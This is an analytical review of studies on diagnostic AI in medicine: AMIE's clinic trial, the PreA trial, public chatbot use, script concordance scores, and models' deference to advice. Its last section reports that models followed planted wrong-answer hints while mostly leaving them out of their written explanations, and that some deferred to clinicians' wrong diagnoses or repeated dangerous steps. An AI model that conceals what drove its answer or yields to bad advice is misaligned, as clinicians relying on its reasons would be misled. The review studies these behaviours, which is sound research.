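In the 44 surveys from providers who had seen AMIE's material, providers rated it helpful in preparing for the visit in 33, were neutral in seven and rated it somewhat unhelpful in four. Providers returned no survey for 38 of the 98 visits, and the 33 favourable answers cover about a third of the total. Busy or unimpressed providers may have been less likely to reply.

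The ten providers who saw the most participants also gave interviews. They compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and said they could spend more of the visit checking information and less collecting it. Some found the system inefficient because the transcript arrived outside the time they set aside for preparation, so they had to review the same patient more than once. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, and research staff had to email each transcript.

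Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed higher after the appointment. However, they filled in the questionnaire after the supervisor had spoken to them, so their answers may partly reflect a reassuring conversation with a doctor. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Real patients consistently rated AMIE lower on trust than actors had, and the actors had no private information at stake.

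Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The title's claim rests mainly on surveys and interviews with patients and providers, and the study had no comparable group of patients who went without the chat. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) were more careful in Google's earlier account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. They wrote that the study could not support quantitative claims about AMIE's benefit over usual practice because it lacked controlled comparisons.

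### A randomised trial before specialist visits

A controlled trial in China tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a report for the specialist the patient is about to see. The researchers randomised 2,138 participants at two centres and analysed 2,069. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in January 2026, and *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI systems that question patients before a visit, summarises the results.

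| | With PreA, no staff assistance | Without PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

PreA shortened the specialist's consultation by about 1 minute 16 seconds, or 29%, but patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time increased. Patients also rated the physician as more attentive even though the visit was shorter, possibly because a physician who already knows the history has more time to listen to what the patient wants to add.

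Random assignment makes this much better evidence of a benefit than the Boston surveys, but the comparison favored PreA because specialists in the control group received a report with only the patient's age and sex. A paper questionnaire about symptoms might have saved some of the same time, so the trial shows that having a history in advance helps, but not that a language model is needed to collect it. Patients also knew whether they had used a chatbot, which could have affected their ratings.

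PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests. A visit might be shorter because the specialist had less to ask or accepted the suggested diagnosis too quickly. As in the simulated emergency described earlier, a wrong initial diagnosis can mislead physicians. Consultation times and communication ratings would not reveal such an error. Future researchers could give some specialists the history alone and others the history with suggested diagnoses, then check both groups' diagnoses against later evidence.

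The trial's time saving may not transfer to other health systems either. A specialist who spends under five minutes with each patient has little time to take a history, so a prepared one is especially useful. In a longer appointment, a doctor might use the report to ask more questions rather than to finish sooner.

### Supervision and its cost

In Boston, a supervising physician watched all of every chat, and another clinician then saw the patient. Each patient therefore took more clinician time than in an ordinary visit, even if the second clinician saved a few minutes. This much supervision was sensible for a first test, but AMIE can relieve a shortage of doctors only if it needs less.

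Alan, a French health insurer, supervises its chatbot Mo more lightly. Mo answers members' questions as part of a medical advice service, and a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. According to Brodeur and colleagues, an evaluation found that Mo was feasible and generally safe, and that physicians rarely intervened and strongly approved of the quality of its conversations. One physician can supervise several chats at once, but a patient may read a wrong answer and act on it before the physician sees it.

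The low intervention rates in both studies are encouraging, but they were measured with a chatbot and a physician working together, so they can't show what would happen without the physician. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, made the same point about the Boston study to Hits Radio, adding that patients had also talked to the supervising doctor afterwards.

Researchers could reduce supervision in steps. Supervisors could read some transcripts only after the chat ends but before the patient acts on anything, and a second physician could count the problems they missed and compare the result with live supervision. AMIE's developers have tried supervision after the conversation, but only with patient actors.

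### Members of the public on their own

Many people already describe their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot with no clinician involved. Andrew Bean and colleagues studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised, preregistered study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The models did well when assessing the cases alone, but according to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, people's decisions did not improve when they used the chatbots, and sometimes got worse.

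Tests with simulated patients revealed a smaller version of this problem, in which a model can diagnose a case when given the facts but fails to obtain them. A human user may also leave out the decisive symptom because it seems unrelated, and a chatbot that answers straight away will never ask about it. Even when the chatbot gives a good answer, the user may misunderstand or disbelieve it, particularly if it lists several conditions and leaves the user to choose.

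AMIE is designed to prevent the first of these by leading the interview, but we can't tell from the Boston study whether it prevents the second. That study's accuracy figures describe AMIE's list, whereas the public study assessed how well people did with the chatbot's help. The researchers in Boston surveyed patients about their satisfaction, the quality of the conversation and their attitudes to AI. They could easily have also asked each patient afterwards what they thought was wrong and how soon they needed care.

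The participants in the public study were not ill. The researchers gave them written case vignettes (Payne, Bean and colleagues, *AI in primary care*, 2026). Someone with a vignette can't answer a question about a symptom it doesn't mention, so good follow-up questions may have helped participants less than they would help a patient. On the other hand, the vignettes had already put the symptoms into words, which real patients have to do for themselves. People who are frightened or in pain might also take more care over the chatbot's answer, or be less able to follow it. The study is good evidence that a model's accuracy alone doesn't measure its benefit to users, but it doesn't establish how real patients would fare, either with the models tested or with the stronger ones available by late 2026.

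EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly people would do with the chatbots. Simulated patients are still useful for comparing two versions of a system or finding out why an interview failed, but much less useful for deciding whether to offer a chatbot to the public.

Payne and colleagues conclude that AI in primary care should be a secretary, not a physician. The PreA trial fits that advice fairly well, because its measured benefits came from preparing patients and specialists for a visit. The Boston study fits it less clearly. AMIE prepared the provider, as a secretary might, but it also gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses, and nobody has tested separately whether that list helped.

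### Comparative trials

Google has launched a nationwide study of AI in real-world virtual care. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam said in March that larger studies with controlled comparisons would follow. Like the AI, a clinician on a call can't physically examine the patient, so virtual care would remove one of the advantages the providers had in Boston.

To show that such a system improves diagnosis, a trial would have to assign patients at random to the chatbot or to ordinary care and follow both groups long enough to discover missed diseases. Reviewers would need to establish the final diagnosis in the same way for both groups, preferably with tests that don't depend on what the chatbot suggested. The trial would also need to be large, because serious missed diagnoses are rare. If they occurred in 1% of ordinary visits and the chatbot halved that rate, the trial would need over 4,500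 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would then be more than twice the size of the whole PreA trial.

Tzortziou Brown called for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care and measure their effects on patients' health, inequality and GPs' workload. Google's own trial could make that comparison, but it would not be independent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the Boston study, and many of the researchers worked for Google.

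## What AMIE's diagnoses show turn by turn

AMIE diagnosed patient actors more accurately than primary care physicians did, but that result doesn't show whether it asked better questions or made better use of similar answers. Tu and colleagues reexamined their transcripts to find out. Brodeur and colleagues later logged AMIE's differential diagnosis after every turn of its conversations with clinic patients.

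### Exchanging the transcripts

In the first actor study, Tu and colleagues had AMIE write two differential diagnoses for each of the 159 scenarios, one from its own transcript and one from the physician's. An auto-rater scored both. If AMIE was more accurate than the physicians because of the questions it asked, its accuracy should have dropped when it worked from the physicians' transcripts.

The difference in accuracy was not significant at any list length from one diagnosis to ten, whether the auto-rater compared the lists with the reference diagnosis (P = 0.49) or with the acceptable alternatives (P = 0.45). The paper shows the accuracies as curves, without percentages. AMIE wrote more than the physicians did, but the two kinds of conversation had a similar number of turns, and the actors typed about the same number of words in each. Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE was about as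 good as the physicians at getting information and better at turning it into a differential diagnosis.

Ravenda and colleagues found the opposite with weaker models in Hx2Dx, where transcripts from a better interviewer raised accuracy considerably. The physicians' interviews evidently contained most of the information AMIE needed.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove equality, though. If switching transcripts changed whether AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 20% of the 159 cases, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from AMIE's questions. The P values are also weaker evidence of equality than they seem. They are the same at every list length because of the correction for testing ten lengths, and the uncorrected value at one of them could have been as low as 0.05.

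As with GLM's interviews in Hx2Dx, the physicians' questions may have revealed what they suspected, and many physicians probably also told the patient what they thought was wrong. Unless the researchers removed those remarks, AMIE could use the physicians' opinions in making its own diagnoses.

The size of AMIE's advantage is also unclear. The auto-rater, unlike the specialists, found no significant lead for AMIE until it counted the first four diagnoses on each list, or the first five when acceptable alternatives also counted as correct. Some of what looks like better interpretation may therefore just be the effect of AMIE's longer lists. The specialists did not score the lists AMIE wrote from the physicians' transcripts.

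The experiment also left out one combination:

| | AMIE diagnoses | Physician diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE's interview | Tested | Not tested |
| Physician's interview | Tested | Tested |

Tu and colleagues' conclusion would have been strongly supported if physicians had diagnosed no better from AMIE's transcripts than from their own. If they had diagnosed better, AMIE's questions would have helped them in a way that AMIE itself did not need, perhaps by drawing attention to a disease they had not considered.

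### The first ten turns

Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose from conversations cut off at various points, and the auto-rater checked whether the reference diagnosis was among AMIE's first three. At every length, AMIE did about equally well with its own conversations and the physicians', with no significant differences. Both usually contained enough information for an accurate differential within the first ten turns. If a turn is one speaker's message, as it is elsewhere in the paper, ten turns is about five questions and their answers.

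This fits the finding by Gruppen and colleagues that primary care physicians often had the right diagnosis from the chief complaint alone. The rest of the conversation can still be useful. For the woman with the red patch behind her knee, Lyme disease is probably among the first three diagnoses once she has mentioned that the patch is growing and that she walked through long grass. Her later answers about the smooth edge and the aching joints could move it from third to first without changing top-3 accuracy. Later questions can also establish how urgent the problem is or which medicines are safe.

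The shortened conversations measure how much information a transcript contains by a given point. They don't show what the physician was thinking then, because AMIE wrote all the differentials afterwards. The results also make final accuracy weaker evidence of reasoning, because if five answers are usually enough, a system could ignore the rest of the conversation and still do well on these scenarios. Actors may volunteer the important symptoms earlier than real patients do, since a scenario usually gives them a prepared opening.

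### Logging the differential with real patients

In the Boston clinic, AMIE wrote reasoning traces and a working differential between turns, and estimated the probability of each diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the diagnoses and their probabilities. An auto-rater based on the same model then judged which diagnoses at each turn matched the final diagnosis from the chart review.

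They called a conversation successful if clinicians had judged AMIE's first diagnosis correct, with a Bond/Graber score of at least 4. There were 55 of these. The other 43 were "unsuccessful", which is a harsh name for some of them:

| Position of the correct diagnosis in AMIE's final list | Unsuccessful conversations |
|---|---|
| Second or third | 18 |
| Fourth to seventh | 15 |
| Not on the list | 10 |

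Even among the ten misses, eight lists included something closely related to the correct diagnosis.

For each turn, the researchers calculated AMIE's average confidence in its leading diagnosis, the entropy of the differential, the Brier score and top-3 accuracy. They based the Brier score on the total probability AMIE gave to correct entries. An invented case with three possible diagnoses shows how these measures can separate:

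| | Early in the conversation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the leading diagnosis | 40% | 70% |
| Probability of each alternative | 30% | 15% |
| Entropy | 1.57 bits | 1.18 bits |
| Brier score if the leading diagnosis is right | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Brier score if an alternative is right | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Only the Brier score shows whether the model is becoming confident in the right diagnosis.

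In the clinic, AMIE's confidence rose and its entropy fell in both groups, and its uncertainty did not differ significantly between them. Top-3 accuracy was much higher in the successful group from the first turn and rose further, while in the unsuccessful group it ended about where it started. Brodeur and colleagues plot all the measures without giving figures for each turn, and don't discuss the Brier score separately. One would expect it to improve in the successful group and to stay level or get worse in the other, as in the invented case.

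### The comparison with physicians

Brodeur and colleagues see three similarities between AMIE and physicians. AMIE's confidence had little to do with its accuracy, which they compare with the studies by Friedman and Meyer. In successful conversations, AMIE was accurate early, and they liken this to expert clinicians, who they say form hypotheses much earlier than novices. In unsuccessful conversations, AMIE did not improve, which they think probably reflects premature closure, citing Krupat's experiment.

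The comparison with experts is weak because studies of expertise give the same cases to different people, whereas here one system saw different patients. High accuracy at the first turn may only mean that the patient had an easy problem, such as a typical urinary infection. Norman's review also found that experts formed better early hypotheses than novices did, but didn't form them faster.

Krupat's study has the same mismatch. All of its participants worked on the same four cases, in which later findings contradicted earlier ones. The clinic's cases were not designed that way, so a diagnosis there may have stayed the same because no later finding contradicted it.

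AMIE's logs would show premature closure if AMIE kept its leading diagnosis after an answer that should have displaced it, or failed to ask a question that would have distinguished between the candidate diagnoses. The published averages don't show whether either happened. They also can't distinguish a conversation in which AMIE never changed its list from one in which it briefly had the correct diagnosis and dropped it.

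Counting changes of diagnosis would not be enough either, because whether a change is good depends on the evidence behind it. *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, a think-aloud study, charted residents' hypotheses as they dealt with patients. Some residents tested a hypothesis too early, found it wrong and had to start again, so they changed hypotheses more often than those who gathered more clues first. In Krupat's study, by contrast, changing the leading diagnosis was associated with getting the case right.

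### Other explanations for the flat accuracy

Brodeur and colleagues grouped the conversations by how they ended, which can by itself make the groups appear to progress differently. Suppose the first diagnosis is right in 50 of 100 conversations, and that ten right diagnoses then become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, purely by chance. Overall accuracy stays at 50%. But accuracy rises from 80% to 100% among the 50 conversations that end with the right diagnosis, and falls from 20% to zero among the other 50. The successful group therefore seems to have benefited from the questions, even though the questions had no effect.

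The effect should be smaller for top-3 accuracy, because an unsuccessful conversation can still end with the right diagnosis in second place. Sorting also can't explain everything, because if accuracy rose in one group and stayed level in the other, it must have risen overall. That overall rise is better evidence than the contrast between the groups that AMIE used its patients' answers, although it depends on the auto-rater.

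Some patients may have needed an examination or test that a chat cannot provide. Suppose a patient has a sore throat, and AMIE gives a 50% probability to a viral infection, 30% to a streptococcal infection and 20% to glandular fever. If the patient's answers rule out glandular fever, the probabilities should rise to 62.5% for a viral infection and 37.5% for a streptococcal one. AMIE may be unable to distinguish between the two with any more certainty without a throat swab.

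AMIE would now be justifiably more confident, but it would still be wrong for three patients in eight. Its confidence would have risen equally in the conversations where its diagnosis was right and those where it was wrong. Rising confidence in both groups is therefore compatible with sound reasoning.

Across a mix of easy and hard cases, however, a well-calibrated model should on average be more confident when it is right. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between AMIE's correct and incorrect diagnoses. That is a bad sign, but with 55 conversations in one group and 43 in the other, they could have missed a moderate difference. They also don't compare AMIE's average final confidence with the 56% of first diagnoses that were correct. If the two were close, AMIE would be well calibrated overall, even if it were no more confident in its correct diagnoses than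 in its incorrect ones.

The chart reviews only slightly support the missing-information explanation. AMIE tended to be less accurate for patients whose diagnosis had been confirmed by a test, but the difference was not significant.

AMIE wrote its probabilities as part of its text, so they don't necessarily reflect how likely the model would be to give the same diagnosis if it ran again. In the validation phase, AMIE starts from its provisional hypotheses and has instructions to improve its confidence before it shares an assessment. A rise in the probabilities near the end of the consultation may partly reflect those instructions.

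Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters, and the published curves combine encounters from both models. If one model gives higher probabilities or has longer conversations, the combined averages could hide a relationship between confidence and accuracy that exists within each model. It would be easy to plot the models separately, though each curve would cover only about half the patients.

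Premature closure could explain these curves, but so could missing information or sorting the cases by outcome. The clinic study also did not track any physician through these cases, so it does not show what a person would have done with the same answers.

### Order, evidence and written reasoning

The logs provide little evidence about stage order because AMIE's developers prescribed both the phases and the running differential. The exchanged transcripts provide even less because AMIE read each finished conversation all at once.

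Two analyses are more useful for studying how AMIE uses evidence. AMIE diagnosed well from conversations it had not conducted, so it could draw conclusions from another interviewer's material. In the clinic logs, its differential diagnoses improved on average as patients answered questions. Neither analysis shows that a particular answer changed the differential by the right amount. The average could improve even if AMIE responded correctly to a few decisive symptoms and carelessly to everything else.

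The logs record the reasoning AMIE wrote, but they don't show whether that reasoning led to its diagnoses, because nobody edited a trace to see whether the diagnosis would change. Brodeur and colleagues conclude from the weak link between confidence and accuracy that giving physicians the reasoning traces would probably not improve their diagnoses. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A physician should not rely on AMIE's stated confidence to decide when to trust it, but a trace might still mention a disease the physician had overlooked. The researchers withheld the traces from the clinic's providers, mainly because they were too long to read before a visit, so the study did not test this.

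### Comparing models and clinicians on the same cases

A direct comparison would give a model and clinicians the same cases and record their differentials after every answer. Existing studies have used parts of this method. Bass and colleagues recorded physicians' diagnoses at two points in each case, and think-aloud studies track hypotheses more closely.

Al Essa and colleagues provide a way to test for premature closure. Their students spent less time per word on a case when the misleading finding came at the beginning, but not when it came at the end. Researchers could measure the length of a model's reasoning after each answer in a similar way. Brodeur and colleagues logged the length of AMIE's reasoning traces, but a shorter trace is only roughly comparable to faster reading, because a model may also write less when it has less to add.

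The experiment could work like this:

1. Before anyone makes a diagnosis, independent physicians divide the cases into those that a good history can solve and those that need an examination or test. The researchers then compare progress within each kind of case, so they don't have to sort the conversations by outcome.
2. In one part, the model and the clinicians receive identical answers in an identical order. After each answer they list their diagnoses with probabilities. Differences here come from how they interpret the evidence.
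3. In the other part, they choose their own questions. The researchers can then see whether a change in the differential leads to a different question.
4. Some cases include a misleading finding, early in one version and late in another, followed by evidence against it. Each clinician sees only one version, while the model can run through all of them many times.
5. A separate group of clinicians gives only a final diagnosis. If they do better or worse than the others, stating a differential at every turn has itself changed how clinicians reason.

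The two main explanations for the clinic results lead to different predictions. If the model settles on a diagnosis too early, a misleading finding should do more harm early in the conversation than late in it, and later evidence should change the model's probabilities too little. If the model only lacks information, it should remain uncertain until someone supplies the missing result, then revise its list of diagnoses correctly.

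For the patient with the sore throat, the odds of a streptococcal infection before the swab are 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. If a positive swab has a likelihood ratio of 20, it raises the odds to 12 and the probability to about 92%. A model that then moves from 37.5% to around 92% was missing only the swab result. If it still ranks the virus first, it has failed to use the result. Clinicians' answers to the same case would show whether they make that mistake too.

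## Tests of separate reasoning steps and of the reasoning models write down

Some researchers test one step of diagnosis at a time. They give a model a case with either a single new finding or a colleague's opinion, and measure how its answer changes. Others test whether a model's written explanation had anything to do with its answer.

### How far a finding should move a hypothesis

Medical schools already have an exam for this step, the script concordance test. Each item describes an uncertain case, names a diagnosis the doctor is considering and adds a finding. The candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend basing the scores on the answers of a panel of 10 to 20 experienced physicians. The credit for an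 answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, describe an item about a 45-year-old man with five hours of chest pain and breathlessness. The diagnosis under consideration is pulmonary embolism, and the new finding is swelling and dilated veins in his right leg, which suggest a clot there. Suppose seven of ten experts choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0:

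| Answer | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 7 | 7/7 = 1 |
| +1 | 2 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the experts disagreed with the majority on this item, so the experts themselves would average only 0.77 on it. A score of 68% on a whole test is therefore closer to expert level than it looks.

Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these items to ten language models in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. These are some of the scores in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study:

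| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.8%. The models matched or outperformed the students on several exams, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

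The models chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely rated a finding as changing nothing. About 30% of the items contained an irrelevant finding, according to *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an interview with McCoy in the student newspaper The Gateway. Doctors ignored these findings, while the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time. University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some changes meant to improve models' reasoning had made their overconfidence worse. That fits o1-preview's score, which was below GPT-4o's, but not o3's first place, although both o1-preview and o3 reason at length before answering.

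The models may have lost some marks because of flaws in the test. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, objects that it rewards agreement with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Custers also thinks 0 is hard to defend as a correct answer. If a finding makes a heart attack less likely in the man with chest pain, pulmonary embolism must become slightly more likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. A model that answers +1 there could be reasoning better than a panel that answers 0, though such a slight increase wouldn't justify +2.

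People may also gain from marking 0 when they are unsure, a habit the models lack. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, calculated that answering 0 to every question would score much higher than random guessing, so a student can earn credit this way without knowing anything.

*Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* (Hudon, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion, that trained models can reliably simulate expert judgement on these tests. But ChatGPT-4o wrote the study's 32 items and language models supplied the scoring keys, so the study is weak evidence about agreement with physicians.

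### Updating a risk from hour to hour

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found nearly the opposite of what McCoy's team had found about irrelevant information. They gave language models the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator, and had them estimate each patient's risk of needing one within the next 24 hours. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open one. Adding neutral information to a record didn't change the model's estimates, and repeating known information changed them by less than one percentage point on average.

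The type of distraction may explain the difference. Writers of script concordance items want a finding that looks relevant, and Fournier and colleagues note that it takes experience to dismiss one. A neutral line in a record is presumably easier to ignore.

Qwen3-8B also responded sensibly to relevant changes. Its risk estimate rose in at least 97% of cases when the researchers made a patient's breathing measurements worse, and fell in at least 87% when they improved the measurements. Larger changes moved the estimate further. Worsening the measurements shifted it more than improving them did, by an average of 45 points versus 26 for the largest changes, although some doctors might consider that prudent in intensive care.

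The model's own earlier estimates caused the trouble. With the current evidence fixed, changing the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points. Giving some weight to an earlier estimate is reasonable, since it might reflect information the model can no longer see. But in ordinary use, when the model could see its real previous answer, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Average error rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested, and larger models weren't consistently better.

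Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator, scoring 0.545 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment shows how this model's estimates change with evidence, but a model that was better at the task might rely less on its previous answer.

### Marks for written reasoning

The R-IDEA score is a ten-point scale for rating the reasoning a doctor writes in a patient's notes. The R stands for "revised", and the other letters stand for the parts the score covers: an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the alternatives.

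Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, applied it to OpenAI's o1-preview, using 20 virtual patient cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching programme. This study is separate from the trial of AMIE in the Boston clinic.

| | Perfect scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
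| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 | 22% |

The two physicians who marked o1-preview's answers agreed on 79 of the 80. The first preprint, from December 2024, was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The version published in *Science* in April 2026 dropped "superhuman", which was wise for this result because R-IDEA measures how completely someone documents their reasoning. A language model can write a full page in seconds, while an attending who reaches the right diagnosis but writes only two lines loses marks.

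A model can also make mistakes and still score highly. The physicians' scores seem to come from an earlier study of GPT-4 with 39 doctors and 20 cases, which MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* summarises. GPT-4 scored higher than the doctors, but its answers contained more instances of incorrect reasoning. The title of a Substack critique, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, describes the problem well.

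o1-preview's lead shrank when the researchers measured something narrower. They counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in the differential at triage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attendings or residents. With at most 18 responses per group, though, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

Another part of the study compared o1, the full version of the model, with two attending physicians on the records of 76 real emergency patients at three points in their care. The table shows how often each gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

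| | At triage | After the emergency physician's assessment | At admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

o1 was ahead throughout, but the physicians improved more as information arrived, by 24 and 20 points against 14. They had more room to improve. Even so, the model's advantage was mostly in guessing well from very little.

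A test of 21 models by Arya Rao and colleagues suggests that a good final diagnosis doesn't require a good differential. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models failed more than 80% of the time when asked for a differential and less than 40% of the time when asked for the final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the weakness appears when information is lacking. This seems hard to reconcile with o1's results at triage. The most likely explanation is that the two studies marked differentials by different standards, since a list can contain the right disease and still omit others that an examiner expects.

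### A second opinion with no new evidence

A doctor may change a diagnosis because a colleague disagrees, even without new information about the patient. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to such disagreement. The researchers presented 1,035 cases to seven models over several turns, always with the same findings in the same order. After the last finding, the model gave its diagnosis. The researchers then told it that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, and asked it to reconsider. It could also decline to answer.

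The first two columns of figures show the share of all cases in which the model replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one or with no answer. The last column shows how many of the wrong replacements the model copied from the clinicians' suggestion.

| Model | Lost after clinicians' advice | Lost after neighbours' advice | Copied the clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.3% | 2.2% | 49% |
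| Qwen3-4B | 5.9% | 1.9% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 1.9% | 88% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24.3% | 6.0% | 91% |
| MedGemma-27B | 38.3% | 1.6% | 97% |
| Med42-70B | 39.4% | 2.3% | 96% |
| Med42-8B | 40.1% | 6.0% | 96% |

The last four, all medical models, gave in most. Fang and colleagues didn't compare the same model before and after medical training, so they can't say whether the training caused this.

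The prompts for clinicians and neighbours differed in wording as well as in the source of the advice. In a control with GPT-5-mini, the researchers kept the conversation and every other word the same and changed only who had given the advice. Final accuracy was 64.9% when the advice came from clinicians and 71.8% when it came from neighbours. This gap is about half the size of the one in the main experiment, so the other differences in wording accounted for much of the rest.

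Fang and colleagues also tested prompts describing panels of five clinicians who disagreed. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 62.4% when one of the five supported the correct diagnosis, 74.4% with two, 83.2% with three and 90.0% with four. Accuracy rose by 12 points from one supporter to two, even though the majority was still wrong. When the prompt named both diagnoses and gave no votes, accuracy was 82.9%, so telling the model that four of the five clinicians opposed the correct diagnosis lowered its accuracy by about 20 points.

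An experienced clinician's opinion is evidence, so deferring to it can be rational. Suppose a model gives its own diagnosis a probability of 70% and an alternative 15%, and clinicians are seven times as likely to favour the alternative when it is right as when the model's diagnosis is right. If they favour the alternative, the odds of the model's diagnosis against it change from 70:15 to 70:105, and the model should switch. In the main experiment the clinicians were always wrong, so deferring to them could only lower the score. A fairer test would make them right about as often as real clinicians are.

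The accuracy figures are probably a little high. When two resident physicians checked a sample, they confirmed only 69% of the matches the auto-rater accepted. This matters less for comparisons between sources, because the same auto-rater scored them all.

### Good and bad advice on the same cases

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult journal cases, sometimes adding a clinician's differential and proposed next steps. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis regardless. A clinician's differential that contained the correct diagnosis raised the share of correct differentials from the models by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while one that omitted it lowered the share by 5.4 points.

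Part of the gain came from copying the right answer, which was available to the models. The losses ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first, but between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings. In the simulated emergency described earlier, doctors who first heard a wrong diagnosis lost about as much accuracy as GPT-4o. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but some newer models may already be less affected by a wrong suggestion than physicians are.

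The models resist bad treatment advice less well. The misleading clinician also proposed next steps that reviewers considered dangerous. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could have killed the patient, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting still repeated 26%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain, a simple precaution, recovered diagnostic accuracy and made the model repeat far fewer harmful steps.

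### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes the main ways to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. One is to alter the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it. Suppose a model's trace for the man with chest pain includes "the right leg is swollen, which suggests a clot". An experimenter changes "swollen" to "normal" and lets the model continue. If it still concludes that he has a pulmonary embolism, the line may not have mattered, or the model may have gone back to the case and noticed the mistake. The other common method is to plant a hint and check whether the explanation mentions it.

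Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran both kinds of test on 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first test, each model gave up to five reasons for its answer, each with a phrase quoted from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They see this as a sign that the models often make up their reasons after choosing an answer.

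That reading is too strong, because the experiment deleted facts from the question and left the reasoning unchanged. One question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Together these point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. A doctor who used all four facts would probably reach the same answer without the silver hair. Exam questions are full of overlapping clues like these, so even a perfectly faithful explanation could produce a low figure.

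Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models, because the deletions made more answers wrong than they corrected. Afolabi and colleagues still report that deletions helped more often than they hurt, because they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. The first share rests on very few cases, since the models initially got only 8 to 14 questions wrong.

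The results with hints are much harder to explain away. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong.

| | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

Following such a direct hint may show obedience more than bad reasoning. Omitting the hint is the more serious problem, because a doctor reading the explanation would find medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. However, the researchers examined only the explanations given with the answers, and a model may have mentioned the hint in working text that its developer does not show.

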